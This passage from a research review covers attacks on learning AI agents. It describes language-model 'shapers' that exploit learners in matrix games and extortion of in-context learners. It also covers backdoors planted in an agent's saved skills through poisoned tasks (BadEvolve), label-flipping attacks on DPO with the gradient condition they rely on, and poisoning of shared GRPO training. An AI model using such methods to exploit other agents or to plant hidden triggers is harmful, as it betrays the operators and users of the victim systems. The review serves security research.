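| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
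| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 4 and its partner earns 0. The payoffs imply that the shaper defected against a cooperating learner in about 96% of rounds. The learner could have guaranteed itself 1 per round by always defecting.

To reach this point, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The learner may have failed to escape because it explored too little. A learner that cooperates 99% of the time defects only about once in the 100 rounds used for each update, so it gets little evidence that defecting would increase its reward.

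In matching pennies, the learner played both heads and tails but had become almost completely predictable. Its losses imply high regret, as did those of M-FOS's opponent in the same game. The learner also adapted slowly because the researchers had cut its learning rate to a tenth of the value used in the other games. They did this because naive learners otherwise settled on fixed moves. The shaper's learning rate was more than twice the learner's, which may have made the learner easier to exploit.

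The result in Chicken required less manipulation by the shaper. A player who goes straight while the other swerves earns 3 and the other earns 1, but both lose 5 if neither swerves. The shaper started going straight early in training, and the learner's best response was to swerve. Pairs of naive learners also ended with one player swerving, but which one varied between runs.

### Testing the shaper's advantage

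The shaper's prompt contained more information than the learner's, so the researchers tested whether this alone could explain the shaper's success. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode. That learner gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, it earned 2.60 and its opponent earned 1.38, but when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the opponent's actions, it earned 1.00 and the opponent earned 3.00. The apparent benefit had come from the model's initial preference for particular letters. ShapeLLM still earned 2.99 against a learner with the new letters.

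This control's counts restarted after every episode, while the shaper's counts lasted for the whole trial. The test therefore does not separate the benefit of a longer memory from the benefit of training on the total reward for a trial.

The researchers also used different letters to create learners that initially chose the first action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Shapers trained against them earned almost as much as before. Presenting the payoffs as a table reduced the shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma to 3.50 and raised the learner's to 0.53. After the researchers reversed the order of the actions, both players initially chose the same action 99% of the time. With this order, shaping in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken required an extra training incentive to explore, and one of the five Chicken runs still failed.

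The researchers trained a separate shaper for each kind of learner and adjusted its training settings to the game and opponent. In the final games, each shaper played against the learner it had trained with. The results therefore do not establish that a finished shaper could steer an unfamiliar learner, as a real attacker might need to do.

### Steering towards cooperation

The same method helped both players in Stag Hunt, where two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt a stag together but 1 each if both hunt hares. Naive pairs settled on hares in 90% of runs, while pairs with a shaper settled on stags in every run. The shaper had no special reward for helping its partner, but its own payoff also rose when the partner hunted a stag.

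In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the extra reward made cooperation the shaper's best response to a cooperating learner. The learner's payoffs stayed the same, so it could still have earned more in any single round by defecting. It learned to cooperate anyway and earned 2.86 per round.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested a richer game, Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives a rock-paper-scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange one message each, then claim coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims. Two players who always claim everything average 27.5 each per round, but they would average 50 if all the coins went to whoever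 valued them more.

Their training method, Advantage Alignment, avoids the second derivatives that make LOLA impractical for large models. It replaces player 1's usual advantage A₁ with

A₁ + βγ A₂ × (discounted sum of player 1's earlier advantages)

where A₂ is the other player's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. If recent rounds have gone well for player 1, training reinforces actions that also help player 2. If they have gone badly, it discourages such actions. The resulting policy resembles tit-for-tat. Training requires the other player's advantages, but the finished agent needs only its own observations.

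Piche and colleagues froze an agent trained this way and trained a new learner to earn as much as possible against it. Both were versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Over eight runs, the learner moved towards cooperation instead of learning to exploit the fixed agent. The fixed agent rewarded cooperation and punished greed within each game, so it did not need to track the learner's updates as ShapeLLM does. However, two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts to train a different model, Olmo 3 7B, became unstable.

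### Victims that adapt within a game

Weis and colleagues' agents learned to adapt in context by playing the prisoner's dilemma with varied partners. Each agent was a small recurrent network with 128 hidden units that processed the history of the game, not a language model.

The main training method trained the network to predict moves, observations and rewards. Before each move, the agent used the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the values of cooperating and defecting. It then shifted its choice slightly towards the action with the higher estimate. After training only against fixed strategies, it could recognise a new partner's behaviour and approach the best response within one game.

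Once the agent's weights were frozen, the same ability let a second agent extort it. The extortioner earned about 0.9 per round. Mutual cooperation earns each agent 1, mutual defection earns each 0, and a lone defector earns 2 while its partner loses 1. With a standard actor-critic method in place of the predictive one, the extortioner earned about 1.25, so its victim could have earned at most about 0.5.

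When two such extortioners played each other, they first became more cooperative within a game, and weight updates then strengthened this change across games. The outcome depended partly on the training method. Pairs trained with the actor-critic method also moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to mutual defection.

Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to matter for language models because these models can also adapt in context. But a language model has habits from its earlier training, and it may interpret a partner's moves differently from a network that has only played the prisoner's dilemma. The group's experiments don't show whether those habits would make the model easier or harder to extort.

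The in-context learner of Sasnauskas and colleagues is closer in design to a language-model agent because it uses the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, but it is a small transformer trained from scratch on decision problems. Besides the choice among five options, Sasnauskas and colleagues tested it in a grid with one goal worth 1 per step and another worth 2. An attacker that could alter 40% of the rewards, each by at most 1, reduced the learner's true reward per episode from 306.8 to 143.5. A learner trained against such attackers earned 242.2 under attack and 267.4 without an attack. The attacker needed access to the reward signal, whereas the extortioner influenced its victim only through its own moves.

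### Agents that save what they learn

Some tool-using agents keep lessons from one task to the next without changing their weights. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one model attempts tasks and another reviews the results. The reviewer writes reusable instructions, called skills, which the first model can load in later tasks.

The attacker adds a limited number of tasks to those the agent learns from. It chooses their instructions and reference answers but cannot edit the skills directly. It aims to make the reviewer write a harmful rule that applies only when a later task contains a chosen trigger. The attacker knows how the learning system works but cannot see the victim's underlying models, skills or records of its work.

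The attacker therefore practises on a substitute agent. A language model proposes poisoned tasks, the substitute finishes learning from them, and the attacker measures how often the resulting skills produce the chosen behaviour. This is the same bilevel problem as in earlier attacks, except that the victim learns written skills instead of updating its parameters.

A simple version of the attack, which improved the tasks using the final success rate and the records of each attempt, worked in only 28.8% of triggered tasks on average. The tests used the model GPT-OSS-120B with four skill-learning systems and two sets of tasks, one involving spreadsheets and the other questions about tables. The attack never succeeded in three of the eight combinations of system and task set.

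The attack can fail because the reviewer leaves out the harmful rule, the agent doesn't load the relevant skill, or the agent loads the skill but ignores the rule. Even an agent that follows the rule may not produce the intended result. Fixing one failure can cause another. In one case, a change to the poisoned tasks raised the rate at which the rule entered the skills from 40% to 80%, but the agent then stopped loading the skill that contained it.

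Lin and colleagues developed BadEvolve, a method that identifies the stage at which an attack fails. It keeps a change only if the attack makes progress, and it records rejected changes to avoid repeating them. They report that BadEvolve substantially outperforms the simpler methods while preserving normal performance.

Lessons can also mislead an agent without containing an obviously harmful rule. *OEP* (2026) describes attacks using experiences that are correct for one task but do not transfer to others. An agent that finds a similar task in its memory may reuse the old method even though it does not apply to the new task.

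### Changing preferences before training

Preference poisoning uses a different channel and requires no attacking agent. Yang and colleagues' label-flipping attack targets direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on stored comparisons between pairs of responses.

Their analysis covers policies that give each response a probability proportional to exp(ψ·θ), where ψ lists the response's features and θ contains the parameters. Let Δψ be the difference between two responses' features, and let o be 1 or −1 depending on which response the label prefers. Reversing the label always changes the gradient of the training loss by

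oβΔψ

where β is a fixed training setting. The change doesn't depend on θ, so the attacker can calculate it before training. If g† is the gradient of the original loss at the attacker's target parameters, the attacker needs a set of reversals whose combined effect is −g†. Training on the altered labels will then lead to the target.

Finding the smallest such set is difficult in general. Yang and colleagues give two methods. One searches for the set using lattices (regular grids of points), and the other, which is faster, picks one label at a time. The faster method provably finds the right labels if their effects point in sufficiently different directions. Yang and colleagues also prove that an exact attack needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) reversals. If ‖g†‖ = 1 and β = 0.1, the attacker must reverse at least five labels.

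In a test with 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both methods found all seven reversals that the researchers had used to construct the target. The resulting policy was 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on clean labels, measured by the sum of absolute differences in probabilities. Constructing the target from reversals guaranteed that the attack was possible, but an attacker who chose a target independently might find no set of reversals that reached it.

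In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model produces several responses to each prompt and learns from how their scores compare. According to *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), if fixed rules score the responses, an attacker has no preference labels to alter.

Language-model agents can also be steered if outsiders supply the responses they learn from. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies GRPO training shared among several participants. Within 20 iterations, a malicious participant could poison more than 60% of the responses from the honest participants' models, and at times all of them. A scoring rule that checks only the final answer could reward a response with the correct answer even if it also contained harmful text.

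### Beyond controlled games

The training schedule in ShapeLLM was unusually favourable to the shaper. The learner updated only on games against the shaper, and each trial contained a fixed number of updates. A deployed model might instead learn from many people at irregular intervals. If an attacker supplied only 1% of the experience behind an update, its early sacrifices would influence the model much less, and the attacker might not know when they had taken effect.

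Language could give an attacker more ways to influence a victim than the single-token moves in those games, but it also makes the victim's response harder to predict. The negotiation experiment included messages and tested whether a fixed agent could resist exploitation and encourage cooperation. It did not involve training an agent to harm a learner through conversation.

Evidence from deployed systems is also limited. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) deliberately covers threats "not yet widely observed in practice". A closer test of harmful shaping would place one attacker among many ordinary partners, hide the update schedule and measure whether the victim still changed in the attacker's favour.
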